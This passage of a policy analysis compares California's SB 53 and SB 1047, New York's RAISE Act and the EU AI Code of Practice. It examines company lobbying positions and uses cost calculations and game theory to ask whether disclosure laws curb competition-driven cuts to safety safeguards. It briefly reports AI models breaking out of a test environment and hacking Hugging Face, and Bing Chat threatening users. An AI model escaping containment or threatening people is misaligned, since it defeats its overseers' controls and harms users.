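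The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misses an incident report, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Honest and reasonable mistakes in public statements are exempt. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but this part of the act sets no civil penalty for them.

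| | SB 1047, final text (2024) | SB 53, as enacted (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| **Harm** | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage in specified cases, and other harms of similar severity | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in three specified cases |
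| **Before training** | Security measures, shutdown capability and a written protocol | No separate duties |
| **Safety document** | Publish and follow a protocol | Publish and follow a framework on ten subjects |
| **Release** | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| **Standard of care** | Reasonable care | None |
| **Audits** | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
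| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk to life or safety |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing safety risks |
| **Oversight body** | Board of Frontier Models, which would approve audit rules and guidance | No board; the Department of Technology recommends new definitions to legislators |
| **Penalties** | Up to 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent, mainly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |
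| **Other remedies** | Damages and injunctions sought by the Attorney General | Injunctions and legal fees in whistleblower cases |
| **Cloud customers** | Identity checks | None |

SB 53 lets the state sue a company for ignoring its own framework even if no one has been hurt. Anthropic had accepted that kind of enforcement in its July 2024 letter. The law also matches four requests that Anthropic made without success in 2024: it sets a 15-day reporting deadline, leaves out both protection for contractors and identity checks on cloud customers, and uses a closed list of harms. These similarities help explain why Anthropic found SB 53 easier to support, though they don't prove that the company caused the changes.

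SB 53 does not include anything like the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed in 2024. It also does not protect companies from existing liability. Its duties apply in addition to those in other laws, so a victim could still sue under ordinary tort law.

### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

Before California voted, the companies had to decide whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers some of the same subjects. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It offers a way to meet the obligations that the EU's AI Act set for providers of general-purpose models, and those obligations began to apply on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with less administrative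 work and more legal certainty.

The Safety and Security chapter, which covers how developers of the most advanced models manage severe risks, is the closest to SB 53. The Transparency chapter offers a standard form for documenting a model. The Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral as signatories of the whole Code.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the EU's AI code of practice. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) notes that the company refused even after the Commission clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Meta argued that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act.

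Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the Code's chapter on safety and security, which covers the most serious risks. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision on 31 July. xAI still had to show by other means that it met the Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company wanted regulation, since the AI Act applied to the company either way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal to sign is better evidence of a real objection to the Code, because the company gave up those advantages.

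### Which companies supported SB 53 before it passed

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and five days before the final vote. By then the bill did not require audits and had the lower penalties. In its endorsement, Anthropic called the compute threshold an acceptable start that might miss some powerful models. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. The amendments had just removed one such power, the Attorney General's authority to change who was covered.

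In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic did not ask for audits, higher penalties or liability for catastrophes. SB 53 partly meets Amodei's 2024 objection to relying on transparency alone, because the state can seek to fine a company that breaks its published framework. But it has no penalty for a framework that was weak from the start, so much of his objection still applied when Anthropic endorsed the bill.

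OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor formally opposed it. On 11 August its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to have California treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements once it signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 by name. The next day, OpenAI (2025) presented the proposal as an alternative to a "patchwork of state rules".

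OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to federal evaluations of its models' national security capabilities. Under Lehane's proposal, it could have met California's requirements through these existing commitments. He argued that national bodies could carry out tests involving sensitive information that a state could not. That is a reasonable argument about testing, but a testing agreement does not replace a public safety framework, and a company can sign a code without following it. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily bear, and to avoid a liability regime that would drive them out of the state.

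The final law gave OpenAI only a small part of this. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A company that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it violates the California act. The act has no similar provision for the EU Code or for the duty to publish a framework.

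The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists Google, Meta and xAI as neither supporters nor opponents. Google and Meta had both written to legislators against SB 1047, so their absence may mean that they found SB 53 tolerable, or that they preferred to leave the argument to trade associations, which voiced most of the public opposition. San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to SB 1047. The committee lists only nine opponents of SB 53, all associations, including four that would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September changes.

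| Actor | Position on SB 53 before passage | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Endorsed it on 8 September 2025 | Signed in full |
| **OpenAI** | Asked on 11 August for the EU Code or a federal agreement to count as compliance; registered no position | Signed in full |
| **Google** | Registered no position | Signed in full |
| **Meta** | Registered no position | Refused on 18 July |
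| **xAI** | Registered no position | Announced on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter |
| **Consumer Technology Association (CTA)** | Opposed, in the committee's list of 11 September | Not applicable |
| **Chamber of Progress** | Opposed, in the same list | Not applicable |
| **CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet** | Opposed unless amended, in the same list | Not applicable |

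The trade groups raised conflicting objections. In a letter that the Senate Rules Committee quotes, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the safety protocols would burden start-ups and that the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague. It also objected to a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the final bill did not contain. The argument about start-ups is weak against the enacted text, which does not require a safety framework from companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

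CalChamber, CCIA and the technology association TechNet objected to the exemption in a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee. They argued that small companies could build dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The expert report had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The groups also wanted clearer limits on responsibility for models that others had modified, at least 60 days to correct violations, and no $1 million fines for paperwork errors.

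Opposition faded once Newsom had signed SB 53. A Project Liberty newsletter reported that most technology firms accepted the outcome even though they had not got everything they wanted. Their acceptance is weak evidence that they wanted the law, because it came too late to affect the vote. Anthropic had endorsed the bill while its support could still make a difference. *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy* (Willing, 2026) reported that OpenAI suggested in August 2026 that lawmakers amend the law.

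### How New York's RAISE Act changed before signature

New York's legislature passed its bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before California's passed SB 53. The Senate approved it by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 on 12 June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Like SB 53, the act required developers to have a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

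The California Assembly committee compared SB 53 with RAISE in September and found the June version of RAISE stricter in some ways. RAISE would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident, applied its whistleblower rules to contractors, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. It lacked two provisions in SB 53, a transparency report for each released model and an annual review of who should be covered.

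Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders and a bill's sponsor. Hochul agreed to sign the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to pass her changes the following year. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that she had proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the technology industry.

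Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened that proposal before she signed the bill on 19 December, although the agreed changes still largely followed California's language. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York also agreed to create an office to receive developers' reports, according to Hochul's approval message, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026.

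Hochul asked for the changes, but it is harder to establish which companies had asked her for them. Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), a press release from the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, refers to millions of dollars of lobbying by "Big Tech firms". Neither description shows what Anthropic, OpenAI or any other frontier developer wanted removed. Anthropic counts RAISE among the laws it has advocated, but supporting the version Hochul negotiated would be a smaller commitment than supporting the June bill.

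The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned developers that the US Department of Justice might challenge it first, because Hochul had signed it soon after a White House executive order aimed at curbing such state laws.

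## What reasons did the companies give for starting with disclosure?

Anthropic's main reason for starting with disclosure was that nobody yet knew enough about the risks of frontier models to write stricter rules well. The company made this case in an October 2024 post and a July 2025 proposal for a transparency framework, and Amodei looked back on it in a June 2026 essay. Other companies used parts of the same argument. Meta complained in 2024 about a mandate to meet standards that did not exist, although it did so to oppose SB 1047.

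### The argument from uncertainty

Together, Anthropic's three documents contain an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier models may soon pose severe risks, but nobody can yet describe those risks precisely enough to write detailed rules against them.
2. Methods of testing for the risks go out of date within months.
3. A law that fixed today's tests and safeguards would hold companies to poor practice after researchers had found something better.
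4. Disclosure costs little and gives legislators the evidence they need to write better rules.

Anthropic concluded that legislators should require disclosure first and add stricter duties when the evidence shows where they are needed.

Anthropic was unsure what the risks would look like, but in its October 2024 post, *The case for targeted regulation*, it urged governments to act within eighteen months. A year earlier, the company had warned that models might pose real cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks within two to three years, and it now believed those risks were substantially closer.

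In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or cause great harm by acting on its own. The company was less sure how such dangers would appear, how to test for them and what would reduce them. He cites an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

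The October 2024 post gives some evidence that tests become outdated quickly. On the hardest section of GPQA, a widely used set of science questions, the best model scored 38.8 per cent in November 2023 and 77.3 per cent in September 2024, close to the human experts' 81.2 per cent. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues more generally that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated so quickly. The GPQA scores support the narrower claim that a particular test should not be written into a statute. A legislature could still require testing and let an agency update the list of tests.

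Amodei bases his warning about fixed rules on Anthropic's experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that if a company sets itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, items that hardly matter will very likely take up 95 per cent of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks will be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times but gives no examples or data, so the 95 per cent is better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Such mistakes are harder to fix in legislation, because a law is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

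The premise that disclosure is a light burden is the easiest to accept, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already published safety frameworks like Anthropic's. For the same reason, a law requiring such frameworks would produce little new evidence at first. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the law would still prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. In December 2025, it also praised SB 53 for letting developers decide how to carry out their safety measures.

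### How Anthropic's proposal narrowed

In October 2024, Anthropic wanted more than disclosure. It asked for published safety policies and test results, with some way to verify them, and for incentives for companies to adopt policies that prevent catastrophes. It also wanted the rules to be simple and narrowly focused. The company thought transparency alone would let developers announce very weak practices, as Amodei had told Newsom in August.

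Anthropic suggested several incentives, but felt strongly only that the mechanism should be flexible. Regulators could name the threats that a safety policy must address, under some standard of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies. They could specify the standards that a policy must meet. Or they could compare companies' policies and hold a developer accountable if its policy fell obviously below best practice.

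These suggestions weaken the case for disclosure alone, because they show that Anthropic thought a law could require good safety practice without fixing the details. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, can become stricter as knowledge improves, since a court can compare a developer's practices with those of its peers at the time.

The July 2025 proposal would have required much less. Developers would publish a safety framework and a system card, and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply. The proposal included no outside check on companies' statements and no separate incentive to strengthen a weak framework. It would have exempted smaller developers, with possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic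 called the measures "interim steps" while industry, governments and academics developed agreed standards, which it thought could take months to years.

Amodei's essay suggests a political explanation for this change. He writes that it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense, and that measures such as transparency laws were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Newsom's veto of SB 1047 makes this explanation plausible. Scientific uncertainty does not explain the change, since the tests were just as immature in October 2024.

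The claim that legislators will not pass a stricter rule is harder to check than the claim that nobody knows how to write one, because a large developer's own requests affect what legislators think they can pass.

Amodei also simplifies the history when he writes that Anthropic concluded transparency was the right approach "at that time". That fits the company's position in 2025, but in 2024 it had asked for transparency, verification and incentives together.

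### What the California experts added

Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their June 2025 California report, which was not written by a company. They quote an international scientific report on AI safety that describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early on limited evidence may lead to measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

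They proposed laws that would produce evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reports. They expected this to add little burden because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also thought transparency could improve a lot before it seriously conflicted with security, trade secrets or innovation. A 2024 index gave 14 major developers an average score of only 31 per cent for transparency about how they reduce risks.

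The report is useful support for Anthropic's reasoning, but it is not wholly independent of the industry. Five of its contributors, including Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Bommasani, had co-written *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They therefore already favoured this general approach before Newsom's group began its work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises five of the article's co-authors, including Li and Liang, for not disclosing ties to for-profit companies.

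Bommasani and colleagues also wanted third-party assessment, which Anthropic had not asked for in July 2025. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, it cited the experts' work in support, although the bill no longer required independent audits.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when it makes sense to start with disclosure. Suppose a serious risk has a 30% chance of being real and would cost society $50 billion if nobody prevented it. A strict rule costs $10 billion and prevents the loss.

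Disclosure costs 1. If the risk is real, disclosure leads the legislature to adopt the strict rule in time with probability *q*, and otherwise there is no rule and the loss occurs. If the risk is not real, the legislature sees this and adopts no strict rule. The expected costs are:

- Doing nothing: 0.3 × 50 = 15
- Strict rule now: 10
- Disclosure first: 1 + 0.3 × [10*q* + 50(1 − *q*)] = 16 − 12*q*

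Disclosure first is better than doing nothing if *q* is above one twelfth, or about 0.08, but better than the strict rule only if *q* is above one half. The loss under disclosure first is 6.4 if *q* is 0.8 and 13.6 if *q* is 0.2, compared with 10 under the strict rule. So it is easy to show that a transparency law improves on having no law, but much harder to show that it improves on a strict law the legislature could have passed instead.

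Disclosure saves money in this example because it spares society the cost of an unnecessary rule if the danger turns out not to be real. If the reports were so unclear that the legislature was equally likely to adopt the strict rule whether or not the danger was real, starting with disclosure would cost 16 − 5*q*. Even if *q* were 1, the total would be 11, which is more than the cost of adopting the rule at once. For disclosure to save money, then, the reports have to help legislators tell real dangers from false alarms.

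The answer also depends on the other figures:

| Change to the example | Disclosure first | Strict rule now | Disclosure first is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 − 12*q* | 10 | *q* is above 0.50 |
| The risk has a probability of 0.2 | 11 − 8*q* | 10 | *q* is above 0.13 |
| The risk has a probability of 0.5 | 26 − 20*q* | 10 | *q* is above 0.80 |
| The loss would be 200 | 61 − 57*q* | 10 | *q* is above 0.89 |
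| A strict rule adopted now has only an 80 per cent chance of preventing the loss | 16 − 12*q* | 13 | *q* is above 0.25 |

The last row represents Anthropic's worry that an early rule would miss the real danger. If that worry is right, and a later rule written with better evidence always works, disclosure can be the better choice even when it leads to a stricter law only a quarter of the time. But the worse the possible disaster, the more certain legislators need to be that disclosure will lead to action in time, and Anthropic warned of harm to millions of people, or even to humanity as a whole.

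The calculation also leaves out options between disclosure and a strict rule. If independent audits added another 1 to the cost of disclosure, then on these figures they would be worth adding if they raised *q* by more than one twelfth, a fairly small increase of about eight percentage points.

### When would disclosure lead to a stricter rule in time?

For this to work, companies must report honestly, readers must be able to judge the reports, and the legislature must act on them. If each has an 80 per cent chance, independent of the others, *q* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, which is barely enough in the original example. If each has a 70 per cent chance, *q* is only about 0.34.

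#### Honest reports

Bommasani and colleagues describe two industries that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the dangers of smoking, while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming fairly accurately, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives, and note that many have called for transparency and published safety frameworks.

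Companies can also leave things out without lying. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report that would have helped researchers understand the cause. Companies may also have a reason not to write a danger down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that such a document could help someone sue them later.

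A disclosure law can change that incentive by making the documents compulsory. SB 53 does so in part, but developers still choose their own tests, so a company can avoid one that might produce an awkward result. Bommasani and colleagues note that compulsory incident reporting can also have low compliance, as with reports of adverse reactions to vaccines.

#### Readers who can judge them

A system card is useful to a legislator only if someone can judge whether its tests were good. Outside researchers could do this, but Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so researchers risk losing access or facing legal action. Without the legal safe harbours that Bommasani and colleagues recommend, readers often have to trust a developer's results.

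Governments need staff and money too. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing compulsory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably much larger. Some commenters on their draft doubted that California had the technical expertise to regulate AI at all. Outside experts also can't correct the Office of Emergency Services if it misunderstands the confidential summaries that developers send it under SB 53.

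#### A legislature that acts

Even good evidence may not lead to a good law. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General reported the link in 1964. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the first regulation, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packets warning that smoking "may be hazardous", the weak wording tobacco companies had lobbied for. Weaker federal rules also overrode states' attempts to set stricter ones.

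Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure can replace action, which some scholars call "transparency washing". They suggest that governments adopt a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing later decisions on it. SB 53 does not specify which findings should lead to stricter duties.

The timing in Anthropic's case is not encouraging. The company had urged governments to act within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026. By then SB 53 had been in force for four months, and New York's RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. In June, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become undeniable and worried that policymakers' first responses were at least a year behind the technology.

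His main example was the cyber capability of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models. He did not credit reports made under SB 53 with revealing the danger, so his account does not show that mandatory disclosure produced the evidence that changed his mind. He was, however, willing to ask for more than disclosure when he thought the evidence had changed. The proposals that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would have let governments block dangerous releases, though the company still expected the list of risks and requirements to need revision.

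### The debate over evidence-based policy

Casper and colleagues often criticize calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, but they agree with much of Anthropic's argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

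Casper and colleagues mainly criticize the use of uncertainty to oppose any new regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks beyond those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence before requiring disclosure makes the evidence harder to get. Anthropic could make the same argument against Casado.

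Casper and colleagues want more process regulation than the 2025 laws contain. They list 15 measures that a government could adopt without first deciding which AI risks matter most. SB 53 includes several of them, such as published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But Casper and colleagues also want developers to register their models with a government body, independent third parties to assess the models' risks, and courts to be able to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. SB 1047 would have given courts that power.

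An auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises without agreed standards for auditing. Developers could object that auditors also lack such standards, as some commenters told Bommasani and colleagues, but this matters only when an auditor has to judge whether a model is safe enough. Uncertainty about the risks therefore doesn't justify leaving out checks on companies' promises, and it may be a reason to include them.

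Some developers also fear that disclosure will lead to liability or stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that such steps were needed. Anyone who defends disclosure as a source of evidence would see that as the purpose of the law.

#### Who controls the evidence?

A deeper difficulty is that the companies under scrutiny produce much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, in 2023. They also cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. If legislators wait for AI research to show that a risk is serious, the industry can strongly influence how long they wait.

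*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested one form of this worry using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The researchers used language models to find the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators by controlling the information they receive.

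This is good evidence that companies do not dominate the published sources in such comments. But the study excluded reports attached to comments, and it measured citations, not influence. It also could not cover the unpublished results of companies' tests on their own models, which are the most important evidence for rules on frontier AI.

A disclosure law gives outsiders some of those results, so companies have less control than they would without a law. They still choose which questions to ask, unless independent evaluators can run their own tests.

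#### Does ignorance justify caution instead?

If nobody knows how large a risk is, a legislature could also decide to be strict until it knows more. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record was poor evidence of safety, but it had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Bommasani and colleagues add that people can reasonably predict some harms, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. They also cite the British government's Stern Review of climate change, which estimated that inaction could eventually cost 5 to 20 per cent of GDP a year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent.

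Amodei would reply that a strict rule helps only if it addresses the right danger. The Stern Review could recommend cutting greenhouse gas emissions because scientists already knew what caused global warming. By his account, nobody in 2024 knew as much about how AI risks would appear or which safeguards would reduce them, so a strict rule might have imposed a heavy burden and prevented little harm.

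He cites the Collingridge dilemma in support, but the dilemma is that early rules may be misguided and later ones may come too late. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, even if this takes years, but it cannot undo a catastrophe. The case for starting with disclosure because of uncertainty is therefore strongest where an early rule would probably miss its target and mistakes can still be reversed.

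## Can a transparency law stop competition from eroding safety practices?

Anthropic also supported a transparency law because it would bind rivals as well as itself, a reason that did not depend on scientific uncertainty. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic warned that without the bill, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It argued that with the bill, developers would compete under the same mandatory disclosure rules.

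The warning covered safety programmes as well as disclosure, but Anthropic described a level playing field only for disclosure. A simple game helps show when a duty to publish would also protect the safeguards.

### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or cut it. The invented scores below measure how well each company does overall, including profits, reputation and whatever value its managers place on safety.

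| | B keeps the safeguard | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 1, B scores 4 |
| **A cuts it** | A scores 4, B scores 1 | A scores 2, B scores 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A scores 4 by cutting and 3 by keeping. If B cuts, A scores 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Whatever B does, A scores 1 more by cutting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept the safeguard. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

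Now suppose both companies have promised the safeguard in their published frameworks, and a law makes any company that falls short of its framework lose an amount *c*. Cutting the safeguard now scores 4 − *c* if the rival keeps it and 2 − *c* if the rival cuts it, so keeping the safeguard is better in both cases when *c* is above 1. Both companies then score 3, and neither incurs the penalty. The law works as a commitment device, an arrangement that lets others rely on a promise by penalizing whoever breaks it.

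A company can't get this result by binding itself alone. If A promised to forfeit a large sum whenever it cut a safeguard, and B promised nothing, A would keep the safeguard and its score would fall from 2 to 1, while B would score 4. A law that binds both companies would instead raise A's score from 2 to 3. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't adopt by itself, even if it isn't unusually public-spirited, because the law leaves it better off.

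Some evidence suggests that safeguards are as burdensome as the game assumes. OpenAI tightened its security after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the new measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI then asked California to add monitoring and security requirements to SB 53, and said it wanted to raise standards across the industry. In the game, a company that already keeps the safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to keep it too. But OpenAI had an interest in stressing the burden, and a delay at one company does not prove that a rival gained from it.

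Companies also sometimes hold back despite the competition. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger controls, because it thought the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. That was only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when officials and customers were paying close attention. A legal penalty would be more useful in quieter periods, when a company risks less embarrassment by cutting a safeguard.

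### How large is the penalty?

In practice, *c* is an expected loss, the chance that the state proves a breach multiplied by everything the company would then lose. The civil penalty under Senate Bill No. 53 depends on the severity of the violation and has a maximum of $1 million, which even the smallest company exposed to it takes in within less than 18 hours. If skipping a test let such a company release a popular model a week early, the threat of one fine probably wouldn't deter the company.

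A company that commits several violations could be fined several times, and if it lost in court, it might also lose customers, staff and influence with legislators. Most of the deterrent has to come from those losses rather than from the fines.

The company also partly controls the chance of proving a breach, since it writes the promise that a court would have to interpret. Suppose a proven breach would cost the company 5 in total. If the state has a 40 per cent chance of proving the breach, *c* is 2 and the company keeps the safeguard. If the company words its framework so loosely that the chance falls to 10 per cent, *c* is 0.5 and the company cuts the safeguard.

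SB 53 also holds each company to its own framework, whatever its rivals have promised. If A has promised the safeguard and B has not, only A risks a penalty for going without it. If A then keeps its promise and B skips the safeguard, A scores 1 and B scores 4, which is the outcome A wanted the law to prevent. A careful company that foresees this has a reason to promise less.

### What happens when a company rewrites its framework?

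A company that wants to cut a safeguard can openly change its promise instead of breaking it. Suppose that changing the promise lowers the company's score by *r*, to account for paperwork, bad publicity and objections from staff. Rewriting the promise and then cutting the safeguard scores 4 − *r* or 2 − *r*, which beats keeping the safeguard whenever *r* is below 1, however large the penalty for a breach. The commitment holds only if both *c* and *r* are above 1.

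If *r* is 0.3, both companies rewrite their frameworks and cut the safeguard, and each scores 1.7, slightly worse than with no law. The safeguard is still lost, but the public at least knows it.

SB 53 keeps the legal part of *r* low. A company that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the act does not require advance notice, an official's approval, or a reason that meets any standard. On a literal reading, a company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the weaker framework four weeks later, though the report it published with the model could not legally mislead readers about the safeguards.

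The justification does have to be honest, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that dropped a test to catch up with a rival would comply if it admitted that reason, but could face a penalty if it invented a scientific one.

SB 53 requires each framework to explain how the developer will revisit and update it. A company could raise *r* for itself by stating there that any weaker version will take effect only after 90 days. Skipping the wait would then violate its own framework. But the act does not require such a delay, and a company that adopted one alone would again be restricting itself while its rivals remained unrestricted.

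Bad publicity may also hurt the first company to weaken its framework more than one that follows. Suppose the first loses 1.2, because journalists and customers single it out, and a follower loses only 0.5. While both companies keep the safeguard, neither gains by cutting it first, because it would score 2.8 (4 − 1.2) instead of 3. If B cuts it anyway, A scores 1.5 by following and 1 by keeping the safeguard, so A follows. Under these conditions, publicity can keep a good standard in place for years, but one company that cares little about its reputation can quickly end it.

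Disclosure can also help without any penalty if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps the safeguard until it learns that the other has cut it, and then cuts its own for good. If companies learn of a cut before the next round, neither gains by cutting first as long as it values the next round's score at least half as much as the current one. If the cut stays secret for one more round, it must value the next round's score at least about 71% as much. Prompt disclosure therefore makes it easier for companies to keep the safeguard, but it helps less when they think an early lead will decide the race, because they then care little about later rounds.

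### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a change of this kind less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

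The game predicts this behaviour. A company that pauses while a close rival continues is in the same position as A when A scores 1, but a company with a large lead can wait without falling behind. The change therefore supports Anthropic's claim that competition puts pressure on safety programmes. It also shows that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed five months earlier, did not remove that pressure, since it does not require anyone to pause.

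Anthropic had described the law's effect more cautiously in December 2025, when it wrote that companies' transparency commitments could not be "abandoned quietly" once SB 53 applied. The February change was public, but SB 53 had little to do with that, because the pledge was in a document that Anthropic had kept separate from the one it wrote to comply with the law.

That compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also explains how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said it would use this framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

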